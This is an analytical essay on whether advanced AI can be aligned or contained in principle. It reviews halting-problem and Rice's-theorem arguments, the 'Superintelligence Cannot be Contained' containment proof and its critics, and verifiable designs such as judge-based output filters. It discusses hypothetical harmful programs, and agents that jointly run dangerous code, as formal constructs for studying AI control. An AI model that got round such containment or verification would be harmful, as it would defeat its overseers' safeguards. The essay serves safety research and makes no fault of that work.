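# Whether artificial general intelligence can be aligned in principle: general impossibility and the single working design

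## The claims and what would prove each

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to act as the people it serves intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be certain a machine's purpose is the one they want. Most of the argument today is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, and superintelligence, an AI far more able than people in practically every field. Some writers hold that nobody could align such a system even in principle, and many of them cite theorems from logic and computer science.

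The 2023 LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposed a prize for a proof that aligning artificial general intelligence is impossible. One reader asked what it would mean for alignment to be impossible and not merely very hard. Another expected a proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A commenter replied that such a proof would not rule out alignment: "We don't need a fully-general alignment tester; we just need one aligned AI." To rule out that one AI, a theorem would have to show that "you can't prove any positive case", and the commenter knew of no problem for which this had been shown.

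The people in that thread had different claims in mind. To state them precisely, let x range over all possible programs. G(x) means that x is generally capable, A(x) that x is aligned, B(x) that people can build x, and K(x) that people can show x is aligned before they run it. V is a testing program that takes another program as input, always finishes, and answers yes or no.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
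|---|---|---|
| No general test | No single procedure correctly says, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned | ¬∃V ∀x (V(x) = A(x)) |
| Non-existence | No generally capable AI is aligned | ∀x (G(x) → ¬A(x)) |
| Unknowability | Capable, aligned AIs may exist, but nobody can show that any of them is aligned before running it | ∀x (G(x) ∧ A(x) → ¬K(x)) |
| Unbuildability | Capable, aligned AIs may exist, but people cannot make one | ∀x (G(x) ∧ A(x) → ¬B(x)) |

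(∃ reads "there is", ∀ "for every", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", → "if … then".)

Non-existence is by far the strongest of these claims. Unknowability and unbuildability only say what follows if some capable program is aligned, so if none is, both are automatically true. Neither of them implies non-existence, and neither implies the other. A company might train an aligned superintelligence by luck and never be able to show that it is aligned. A mathematician might prove that a design is aligned when running it would take more memory than could be made from all the matter there is.

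The no-general-test claim implies none of the others. If one particular program c were capable, aligned, buildable and known to be aligned, it would be a counterexample to non-existence, unknowability and unbuildability. The no-general-test claim could still be true, because a procedure that is right about c may be wrong about another program. So a person can accept every theorem about general tests and keep looking for c without contradiction.

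### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The theorems in question nearly all descend from one argument. Some programs finish their work and stop, and others run forever, perhaps because of a mistake that sends them round the same loop. A tool that could tell which was which, for any program and any input, would be very useful to programmers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such tool. The mathematician Bjorn Poonen gives a short version of the proof in a survey of results like it (Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*), and with its steps drawn out it goes like this:

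1. A program is a piece of text, and a piece of text is easy to turn into a number. A program can therefore take another program as its input, or even itself.
2. Suppose that some program D solves the problem. Given any program p and input x, D always finishes and correctly outputs whether p halts on x.
3. Use D to write a new program H. Given a program x, H runs D to find out whether x halts when its input is x itself. If D outputs "halts", H goes into an endless loop. If D outputs "runs forever", H stops.
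4. Now run H on H. If D's output is that H halts, H loops. If D's output is that H runs forever, H stops. D is wrong either way, so D cannot be what step 2 supposed.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each cell records whether the program halts or runs forever on that input. The diagonal consists of the cells where a program's input is its own number. H does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so it differs from every row in at least one cell, even though H is a program and should have its own row.

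For each proposed tester D, the proof constructs one program that D gets wrong, which is a narrower result than its reputation suggests. Anyone can find the right answer for that program by reading D's output and concluding the opposite. A different tester could also get it right, but would get some other program wrong.

Some readers suspect that the impossibility argument is a trick of self-reference, like the sentence "this sentence is false". *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) partly answers them with a machine-checked proof that uses no self-referring program. It starts from another undecidable problem, deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. This mostly shifts the suspicion to the equation problem, because the usual proof that it is undecidable itself relies on the halting problem, as Poonen notes.

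In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to program behaviour in general. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Alignment falls under the theorem if it is treated as a property of behaviour, and the proof is short enough to give directly for alignment.

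Suppose a procedure T could decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. A program that runs forever with no visible effect harms nobody, so let it count as aligned, and let m be a misaligned program. For any program p and input x, we can write a program q that first runs p on x, out of sight, and then behaves exactly as m does. If p never halts on x, q runs forever with no visible effect, so it is aligned. If p does halt, q behaves like m and is misaligned. We could therefore use T to decide whether p halts on x. No procedure can decide this for every p and x, so T does not exist. If an idle program instead counts as misaligned because it serves nobody, the same argument works with an aligned program in place of m and the answers swapped.

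A reduction proves that a problem is unsolvable by showing that a solution to it would also solve an older problem known to have no solution. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a reduction in 2021 to prove that no program can check every other program for harm. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) applied Rice's theorem to alignment, defined as a condition on an AI model's outputs given its inputs. They also noted that people can still list infinitely many provably aligned AIs by building them from provably aligned parts.

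Rice's theorem applies to a property only if some programs have it and others don't. If no program is both generally capable and aligned, a procedure that always answers "no" decides that property correctly. So anyone who uses Rice's theorem to show that the property is undecidable has assumed that a capable, aligned program exists, which the non-existence claim denies. The same goes for a test that only has to be right about capable AIs, because always answering "no" would be correct if none of them were aligned. For capable systems, then, undecidability and non-existence are incompatible, though arguments that alignment is impossible often present them together as if they supported each other.

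*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a weaker tester, one that need not always finish but must back every approval with a proof that a machine can check. In the paper, a rulebook approves a program when it finds a finite certificate that the program obeys a rule such as "never open the safe". Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook approves all the compliant programs and only those. A violation can be confirmed by running the program, because if the safe opens, the record of the run proves it, but no finite record can show that the safe will never open. For two other rules, that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that it must eventually answer every request, no rulebook can list exactly the compliant programs, and none can list exactly the violators either.

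Another way around the impossibility result is to note that real computers are finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so after that many steps it must have halted or begun to repeat itself, and waiting that long settles whether it halts. This is correct but of little practical use. With 300 bits, enough for a few dozen letters of text, 2^m exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is never wrong must take on the order of 2^m steps on at least one short program.

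These are worst-case results about procedures that must handle every program anyone might submit, including programs written to defeat them. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was adversarial rather than typical. He explicitly declines to conclude that deployed AI agents fail or that checking them is hopeless.

### One program is never undecidable

The alignment of a particular AI cannot be undecidable in the sense that Turing's and Rice's theorems use, though people sometimes say it is. A problem is undecidable in that sense when no algorithm gives the right answer in every one of infinitely many cases. As Poonen points out, a problem with only one case is always decidable, because either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if we don't know which.

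The theorem in the first part of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) rules out a universal procedure, meaning one that works for all fixed systems. It is not a statement about one AI, although the paper describes the object of that part as a single, fixed Turing machine, tested once against a single property. "Fixed" means that the system does not change while somebody examines it.

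A given set of axioms may contain no proof that a particular program is safe and no proof that it is unsafe. Logicians call this undecidability too, and the double use of the word causes much of the confusion. Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program whose safety depends on a hard question. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. The conjecture was an open problem when he wrote, with no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of practical length. The difficulty is that mathematicians had not yet settled the conjecture, and a proof of it would immediately prove the program safe.

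For a given set of axioms, the gap can be permanent. Poonen shows how to get from one sense of "undecidable" to the other, and his reasoning also applies to safe programs. Take any axioms that a computer can list and that prove nothing false about programs. If they settled the safety of every program, a computer could test any program by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the program's safety. No such general test exists, so the axioms must leave the safety of infinitely many programs open. Those programs must all be safe, because an unsafe program does something unsafe within a finite run, and the record of that run proves it unsafe.

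Some safe programs therefore cannot be proved safe in a given theory. This is the closest the classical theorems come to the unknowability claim, but it falls short in two ways. First, provability depends on the axioms. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. No such certificate exists, so it searches forever and the safe stays shut. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is safe. Second, the result shows only that *some* safe programs lack a proof, so the one we care about may still have one. The unknowability claim requires that *every* capable, aligned system lack a proof.

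### The capability condition

The claim that no positive case can have a proof is false for programs in general. A program that prints one harmless line and stops can be proved harmless by reading it. The forum post's author accepted this when a reader suggested a possible example of an aligned system. He replied, "Functioning thermostats are aligned," and explained that he wanted to exclude a guarantee "all the way up", at ever higher levels of intelligence. The claim therefore depends on G(x), the requirement that the system be generally capable, and any argument for unknowability has to use that requirement. An argument that would apply equally well to a thermostat proves too much, so it must contain a mistake.

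The ability to carry out any computation does not by itself put a general AI out of reach of proof. For example, an interpreter, which is a program that runs any other program it receives, can be changed to skip every instruction to open a safe. It can still compute anything that any computer can, and nobody can predict everything it will do, but it will provably never open the safe because it skips every instruction to do so. Acting as people intend, unlike opening a safe, is not a single instruction that a programmer can point to, and a capable system may do harm through actions that look innocent one at a time. This may turn out to be a serious obstacle to proofs of alignment, but it is different from Turing's and needs a separate argument.

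In the forum thread, the reader who expected a halting-type proof revised his suggestion. He now proposed that a system general enough to understand and alter its own program could not also guarantee that it would stick to any given values. The other side offered as a counterexample a program that repeatedly edits and restores its own code within provably tight limits. He did not accept this as a refutation, but admitted that he did not know how to make his idea precise. I think both sides were right about the state of the argument, since the program is too trivial to meet the capability condition and his suggestion, without a definition, does not establish anything about programs that do meet it.

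The proof required depends on how capable an AI the claim covers. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, aims for a middle ground between safe access to some minimal, specific ability and a solution that we can trust to keep working up to an AI as intelligent as physics allows. A proof that no AGI can be aligned would also rule out aligning a superintelligence, assuming that a superintelligence counts as an AGI. But a proof that only covered an AI at the physical limit would not show that less capable systems can't be aligned.

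### Evidence for and against each claim

Proving that no general test for alignment exists requires a reduction, which Rice's theorem provides. If alignment is defined as a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, the theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned, and the mathematics leaves no serious room for dispute.

Non-existence, unknowability and unbuildability are universal statements about capable systems, so a proof of any of them has to cover every such system, including designs nobody has thought of. A list of failures is not enough, however long, and neither is a proof that today's training methods cannot produce an aligned AI, unless it also shows why all other methods must fail. A single example can refute any of these claims, but the kind of example depends on the claim. Refuting non-existence only requires showing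 that a capable, aligned system is possible, even if nobody could find or recognise it. Refuting unbuildability requires an example that people can make. Refuting unknowability requires an example that people have grounds to believe is aligned before anyone switches it on.

The commenter who wanted "one aligned AI" pointed out that we could still be 99.9% certain without being mathematically certain. If K(x) means "there is a proof", the unknowability claim rules out only a proof, not the confidence we could get from careful testing and good theory. The stronger conclusion, that we could never have good reason to trust such a system, also requires an argument against these weaker kinds of evidence.

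Großmann's paper illustrates how these claims get confused. Its title says that alignment is not solvable, which sounds like a claim that no aligned AI can be built. Part of the argument, though, rests on theorems about verification, and Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann defends using the worst case because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations. This is right about situations, since an aligned AI has to behave well in every one it may meet, and a proof about one AI would have to cover them all. But the theorems of Turing and Rice are about the worst case over *systems*, and someone who is free to choose the design does not have to verify the worst one.

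Anyone who offers an example also has a burden of proof, which lies mostly in defining A(x). Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, any of which one might want an AI to follow. A theorem needs one exact definition, and "never opens the safe" is exact because it leaves out nearly everything else one might want from an AI. A proof that some capable system meets a formal definition of alignment would refute the unknowability claim for that definition. Whether it would also refute the claim for alignment in the ordinary sense depends on how well the definition captures what the system's users want from it.

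## The proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to derive a limit on advanced AI from the halting problem. It argues that nobody could reliably keep a superintelligence from harming people. Containment is narrower than alignment. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a box forever would prevent the harm, but it doesn't count as containment because the machine could no longer do what it was built for.

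The proof simplifies the task by assuming that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The remaining question is whether an algorithm can predict if the machine will hurt anyone.

### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

The paper models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containment then needs two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) runs Harm first, then blocks R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE. Harm must always finish, and it must get its answer without letting R affect the outside world, because otherwise the test itself could harm people.

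Theorem 1 is that no such Harm exists. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right for every program R and every input D.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair (T, I), where T is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, and I is an input for T. HaltHarm first runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
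3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine is cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the second line.
4. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE exactly when T halts on I. Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A working Control can't exist either, because anyone could learn whether T halts by seeing whether Control let HaltHarm run.

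This construction is nearly the same as the one that proves Rice's theorem for alignment, with HarmHumans() in place of a misaligned program. The difference is that the program under test is always HaltHarm, and only its input changes. No algorithm can correctly decide, for all of the infinitely many inputs, whether HaltHarm will harm humans. So "we only need to check one program" is not yet a full answer to the paper.

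### From every program to a superintelligence

Assumption 2 connects Theorem 1, which is not about intelligence, to superintelligent machines. It has two parts. First, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any other Turing machine from its description, and D must include all the inputs such a machine can take. Second, the language of R must contain at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people in a finite time. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligent machine is, for their purposes, a superset of the Turing machines. It follows that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

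Two programs that satisfy the assumption show how much this establishes. The first, HaltHarm, runs any Turing machine and then calls HarmHumans(). It is two lines long and has almost no intelligence. The second, Quiet, also runs any T on any I, but it stores the result in its own memory and stops. Its language has a HarmHumans() operation, but Quiet never calls it. Harm(Quiet, D) is therefore FALSE for every D, so a Control built for Quiet could let it run.

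The assumption therefore covers some machines that are trivial to contain and others that no algorithm can contain. The corollary is true if it means that no single method can contain all of them, but this repeats the claim that there is no general test, for a class of programs that has little to do with intelligence. The proof does not support the conclusion that "superintelligence cannot be contained", which would require that none of these machines can be contained.

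The argument could be repaired for one particular superintelligence S if, for every program T and input I, an algorithm could construct a situation in which S harms people exactly when T halts on I. No algorithm could then predict in every situation whether S would harm people. But such an S harms people in infinitely many situations, because infinitely many computations halt. The harming problem is easy for a machine that never harms anyone, since "FALSE" is always the right answer. Even the repaired argument applies only to machines that are already dangerous, so it cannot show that a safe one is impossible. Whether people could recognise a safe one is the unknowability claim, which the theorem does not address.

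The 2021 text is more careful about this than Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues' first version (2016), which has the same theorem, assumption and corollary. The 2021 abstract replaces "containment" with "total containment". The text also adds that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable, and that the corollary means no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of the problem. According to the 2021 text, the best case in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but still positive. Even this is too strong for a particular machine, since the error rate for Quiet is zero.

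The paper kept its title, and readers took it literally. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release from January 2021, credits the team with showing that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists "uncontainability" among the theorems of AI safety and attributes it to the undecidability of harmful properties "in complex programs", although the proof does not depend on complexity. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, read the paper more precisely. He wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it does prove the problem unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs".

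The proof also depends partly on its two-sided definition of containment, which requires control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't apply to a cautious gate that sometimes refuses a harmless program. Pérez-Acle, who builds on the same reduction, shows that a gatekeeper need not classify every program. It can work from a checkable list, provided that the list includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Whether a useful superintelligence would get onto such a list depends on that system's design.

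### The Cambridge reply

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the press coverage with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but rejects the popular conclusion. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Programmers can also write code that is easier to check, and CSER mentions verified operating systems as a success.

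The analogy is better than CSER makes it, although HaltHarm might seem to spoil it by being a particular program that every tester fails on. Pythagoras' theorem covers infinitely many triangles, and nobody proves it by measuring them one at a time. A proof that an AI is safe could likewise cover infinitely many situations, as the proof for Quiet does.

CSER also claims, less convincingly, that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a natural counterexample, the busy beaver. This is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols before halting as any machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm can decide in general which machines are busy beavers. When the paper was written, the five-state record was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines,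 which nobody had designed to be obscure, had neither halted nor been proved never to halt.

Later work favours CSER on the larger point. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines, including those 40 cases, with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that undecidability here means the complexity of the deciding algorithm has to grow without limit as the number of states grows, not that any given number of states is out of reach. They suggest that a superintelligence, with far more states, must be harder to inspect than a busy beaver. That is plausible for a machine picked at random, but size alone doesn't make a program hard to check. For example, adding a million lines of unused code to Quiet would not make it more dangerous.

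CSER's reply to Assumption 2 is more important. Engineers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". CSER replies that a person could carry out any program by hand, but people choose which programs to carry out and have reasons for their choices.

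The ability to simulate any program doesn't imply that a system will run any program. A bare universal machine runs whatever arrives on its tape, but in a system that has an interpreter as one tool among others, some other part of the system controls what goes into the interpreter. Running arbitrary programs is also not enough for the argument, since the proof of Theorem 1 itself relies on the fact that running T on I harms nobody. For the harming problem to be undecidable, R must run an arbitrary program *and then* let the outcome determine whether it hurts people. Assumption 2 doesn't establish this, because it provides only the ability to simulate any program and a vocabulary.

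A ban on arbitrary subroutines would make many AI systems much less useful, though, because they now write and execute code, and the ban would limit them to programs that somebody had approved in advance. A milder restriction is to put a time limit on each program and a barrier between its result and the system's power to act. The time limit removes the halting problem but, by Pérez-Acle's lower bound, not the computation needed to predict what the program will do.

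### The authors' answer in advance

Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered looking only at restricted classes of programs, and their answer appears in both versions. They grant that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements, works for tasks such as train scheduling because the programs and inputs are highly restricted. But they argue that a superintelligence's makers would write it in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, and would give it powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. Without these, it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

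The point about language is mistaken, because a programmer could write Quiet in such a language too without making Quiet any harder to understand. The point about inputs is stronger. A program that deals with people can do harm through their reactions, and Harm would have to simulate the people as well to predict those reactions by simulation. But a larger range of inputs does not by itself rule out a proof that covers them all.

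The remaining argument is their judgement that "available formal verification techniques" are unusable on this scale. They may well be right, but this is a claim about the state of engineering. It doesn't follow from Theorem 1, and better techniques could overturn it. A verifier would also need an exact definition of harm for a system that manages epidemics, and the paper assumes that someone can supply one. Defining harm may be harder than improving the verification techniques. CSER doesn't claim that restricted designs will be enough, or even that advanced AI will be predictable in practice. It calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

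### Fox on what Rice's theorem covers

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes the use of Rice's theorem itself. Fox points out that many things people want from a machine depend on how it arrives at its outputs, as well as on the outputs. Fox calls any set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that give the same output for every input either all have it or all lack it. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits, so it doesn't cover a syntactic trait such as "has seven states", which anyone can decide by counting.

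Fox suspects that containment is a syntactic property. Suppose a machine M never outputs a secret. A second machine writes the secret on its tape, erases it, and then does what M does. The two compute the same function, but someone watching the second machine's memory could learn the secret, so only M is contained. Being moral may also be syntactic, because it can depend on speed. Fox imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to avoid going over a cliff. A machine that nearly always deliberated for too long would not count as moral, however good its eventual answers. Programmers can slow any program down with idle loops without changing what it computes, so a property that includes a time limit is never semantic, unless no machine has it.

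Fox grants that if only outputs matter, as in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, containment is a semantic property and undecidable. Fox says the question is open under the richer definition.

The correction to Rice's theorem is sound, but it changes less than Fox suggests. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, because it reduces the halting problem directly to the harming problem. A direct reduction also works for traits with time limits. For any T and I, one can write a program that, given an input n characters long, runs T on I for at most n steps. If T halts within those steps, the program does something terrible, and otherwise it behaves well. The program always responds promptly, and it behaves well on every input exactly when T never halts on I. A general test for "always behaves well and answers in time" would therefore solve the halting problem, provided that the time limit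 allows enough time for the simulation. The same construction applies to Fox's contained machines, as long as simulating an unrelated machine does not itself leak a secret. Fox accepts that a syntactic trait can be undecidable, and these traits are examples, so changing the definition does not make a general test possible.

The objection is stronger against a side claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem prevents anyone from even deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox conjectures that intelligence involves speed, and asks whether people would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. If speed matters, Rice's theorem alone does not establish Alfonseca and colleagues' claim.

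Towards the end of the paper, Fox reaches the same point as CSER with a different argument. All these results are about judging an arbitrary machine, and Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if people had to work out how to control a machine they were simply given, "we would be toast". But people decide what goes into the machines they build. Fox also worries that developers understand many deep learning models so poorly that the models might as well have come from outer space, which seems more troubling for CSER than any theorem about halting. Being free to choose a program that is easy to check does little to help developers who get their programs by training them and cannot read the result.

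### Where "undecidable" becomes "misaligned"

A much stronger claim appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, announce a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. This is the non-existence claim. The article leaves the formal proof to its supplement and describes it there as a proof, based on the halting problem, that controllability and convergence of behaviour are undecidable. The earlier version, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues' *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), has an argument of this kind in its main text, under the heading "Limitations". It runs as follows:

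1. An agent converges if, for every input, its outputs settle into a stable pattern as the agent evolves. It diverges if, for some inputs, they never settle.
2. For any Turing machine M and input x, build an agent A_M that simulates M on x. If M halts, the agent's output becomes constant. If M never halts, the output keeps changing.
3. A test for convergence would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such test.
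4. The same holds for A_M "and by extension, any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.
5. Steering an AI's behaviour is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason".

The first three steps prove an ordinary undecidability result about a family of purpose-built agents. The fourth extends it to any language-model agent without showing that a given chatbot behaves like A_M. This is the same invalid step from "not all" to "none" as in the containment proof.

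The fifth step infers "uncontrollable" from "undecidable", and the proof then moves from "uncontrollable" to "misaligned". This step confuses predicting an outcome with causing it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it would halt by itself, yet a timer that stops programs after an hour makes all of them halt. Similarly, freezing an agent's output after its thousandth update makes every agent converge, including every A_M, without requiring a solution to the halting problem.

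Convergence also isn't the same as alignment. An agent whose output settles permanently on a harmful instruction has converged, while a good assistant may keep changing its answers as the facts change. Human values and intentions don't appear in the proof, so it can't establish that a system goes against them.

The 2025 version also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It claims that a general AI will meet such statements and have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, with possibly unpredictable results. But an AI can leave a statement open if it can't prove it, and being unable to prove something about arithmetic doesn't compel it to harm anyone. To get from incompleteness to misalignment, the paper would have to show that every capable system's good conduct depends on one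 of the unprovable statements.

Their practical proposal is hard to reconcile with their theorem. Since alignment cannot be forced, they recommend an ecosystem of competing AI agents with different aims, in which people and friendlier agents counteract the harmful ones. But if steering an AI were impossible, the friendlier agents could not do it either. The 2025 version adds that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. For n independent agents that each turn harmful with probability p, that chance is indeed pⁿ, but the chance that at least one turns harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n. With ten agents and p = 0.1, the chance that all turn harmful is one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Which figure matters depends on whether the other agents can stop a harmful one, and neither the formula nor the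 halting problem answers that question.

To test how easily language models sway one another, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates, on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. One group used proprietary models, including ChatGPT, and the other used open models, which anyone can download and modify. Each group included agitators who tried to break up any consensus. The models took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. Software scored the comments for meaning, emotional tone and complexity, and the researchers counted a sharp combined shift in these scores as a change of opinion.

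The open models changed opinion often by this measure, and their comments spread over more than 12 clusters of meaning. The proprietary models seldom shifted and peaked at five clusters, according to the 2025 version. But a single human expert provoked the proprietary models, while two AI agitators, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, provoked the open ones, so the design can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of the agitators. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the second agitator probably explains some of the difference. The scoring is also a rough guide to opinion, since a model may score as having changed its mind when it has only made a new point in a different tone.

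None of this bears on the theorem, which sets no limit on running time, because every debate had to stop within 45 minutes. If the results bear on the larger question at all, they count slightly against the authors. They attribute the steadiness of the proprietary models to guardrails, the restrictions that developers build in, and write that these "ensure alignment with human values". Ten debates are too few to support that conclusion, but it is an odd claim to make alongside a proof that forced alignment is unattainable.

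## An AI built to halt and to pass a judge

Under the theorems of Turing and Rice, developers can still choose a program that is easy to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues describe a class of such programs. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and argue that alignment should instead follow from an AI's architecture. The article expands their 2024 paper, which applied Rice's theorem to alignment.

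AI researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means stating the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the AI really pursues it. Melo and colleagues assume the outer problem is solved and ask only about the inner one.

### The judge and the halting requirement

The objective is a judge function, J(i, o), a program that returns 1 if an AI's output o is an acceptable response to an input i and 0 if it is not. The output could be text or a command to a robot's motors. A model M is aligned if its output M(i) satisfies J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i. Melo and colleagues assume that J rejects at least one output, and that every input has at least one acceptable output, which they write as o⁺.

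If M never finishes, J has nothing to evaluate. Melo and colleagues therefore also require that the AI always halt, reaching a final state after a finite number of steps.

### Building from proven parts

The construction starts with a finite set of base models that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Melo and colleagues call these the axioms. Suppose there are two base models, a and b, and one operation, which runs one model on the output of another. The possible systems are a and b, then aa, ab, ba and bb, then the eight with three parts, and so on. There are finitely many of each length, so a list in order of length never ends but eventually reaches every system. Each system comes with a proof that it has the property, because the steps used to build it start from models that have the property and preserve it throughout.

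Such a list does not give people a way to test a given program, since, as Pérez-Acle notes, they may be able to generate a set mechanically without being able to decide mechanically what belongs to it. This is a problem for someone who receives a finished program without its recipe, but not for a developer who starts from the recipe. The list also leaves out infinitely many aligned programs, which is not a problem if it includes a capable one.

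Melo and colleagues show only that their operations preserve halting. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, each of which finishes in a finite time, so any finite stack of them does too. But combining components that a judge approves can produce a system that it rejects. Suppose that J approves a new heater setting if it is within one degree of the old one. A component that raises the setting by one degree passes, but two of them in a row raise it by two degrees and fail. Combining components does preserve the rule "never higher than the old setting", because that rule is transitive, meaning that if J approves m as a response to i, and o as a response to m, it also approves o as a response to i. Much of what people want from an AI is not transitive. For example, an acceptable summary of an acceptable summary may leave out something important.

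Whole agents can fail in the same way. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent that only sends a number and another that runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number. Each is safe alone, but together they are unsafe if the numbers match. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that combine their capabilities, and concludes that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee for the whole system. That is true if nobody checks how the components are joined. Ensuring that no agent asks to run the dangerous program is not enough either, because Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can compute it in pieces. One runs a harmless program and sends the result to the other, which runs a second harmless program on it. These examples do not refute Melo and colleagues'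 scheme, which requires a proof for each operation. They do show how hard it may be to compose aligned language models, a problem that Melo and colleagues leave to future research.

### Checking every input

If a network always halts and its inputs are L bits long, we can decide whether it is aligned by running it on all 2^L possible inputs and checking whether J approves every output. When L is 10, a laptop can check all 1,024 inputs in a moment. A computer that made a billion billion checks a second would need two weeks for 80 bits and about 40,000 years for 100. A message of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, and the number of possible messages has more than 2,400 digits. The problem is still decidable for inputs that long, because the procedure would finish with the right answer, but nobody could carry it out.

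Melo and colleagues mention a shortcut. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and behave as a linear function within each, so one could check each region instead of each input. This may help with small networks, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and J must be simple enough that one calculation can check a whole region.

According to the article, an AI's alignment is decidable if the AI always halts. But decidability also requires a limit on input length. Without one, the halting problem arises again even for systems that always answer promptly, as it does for Fox's traits with time limits. The network example avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length.

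### Filtering the output

The second route to a guarantee needs no exhaustive check. It puts a filter F after the model:

F(i) = M(i) if J(i, M(i)) = 1, and F(i) = o⁺ otherwise.

If J approves M's output, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a default that J approves. The filtered model is aligned with respect to J on every input, provided that M and J always halt. The filter handles inputs one at a time, so it works even if there are infinitely many. It is consistent with Rice's theorem because it produces an aligned program without determining whether M was aligned.

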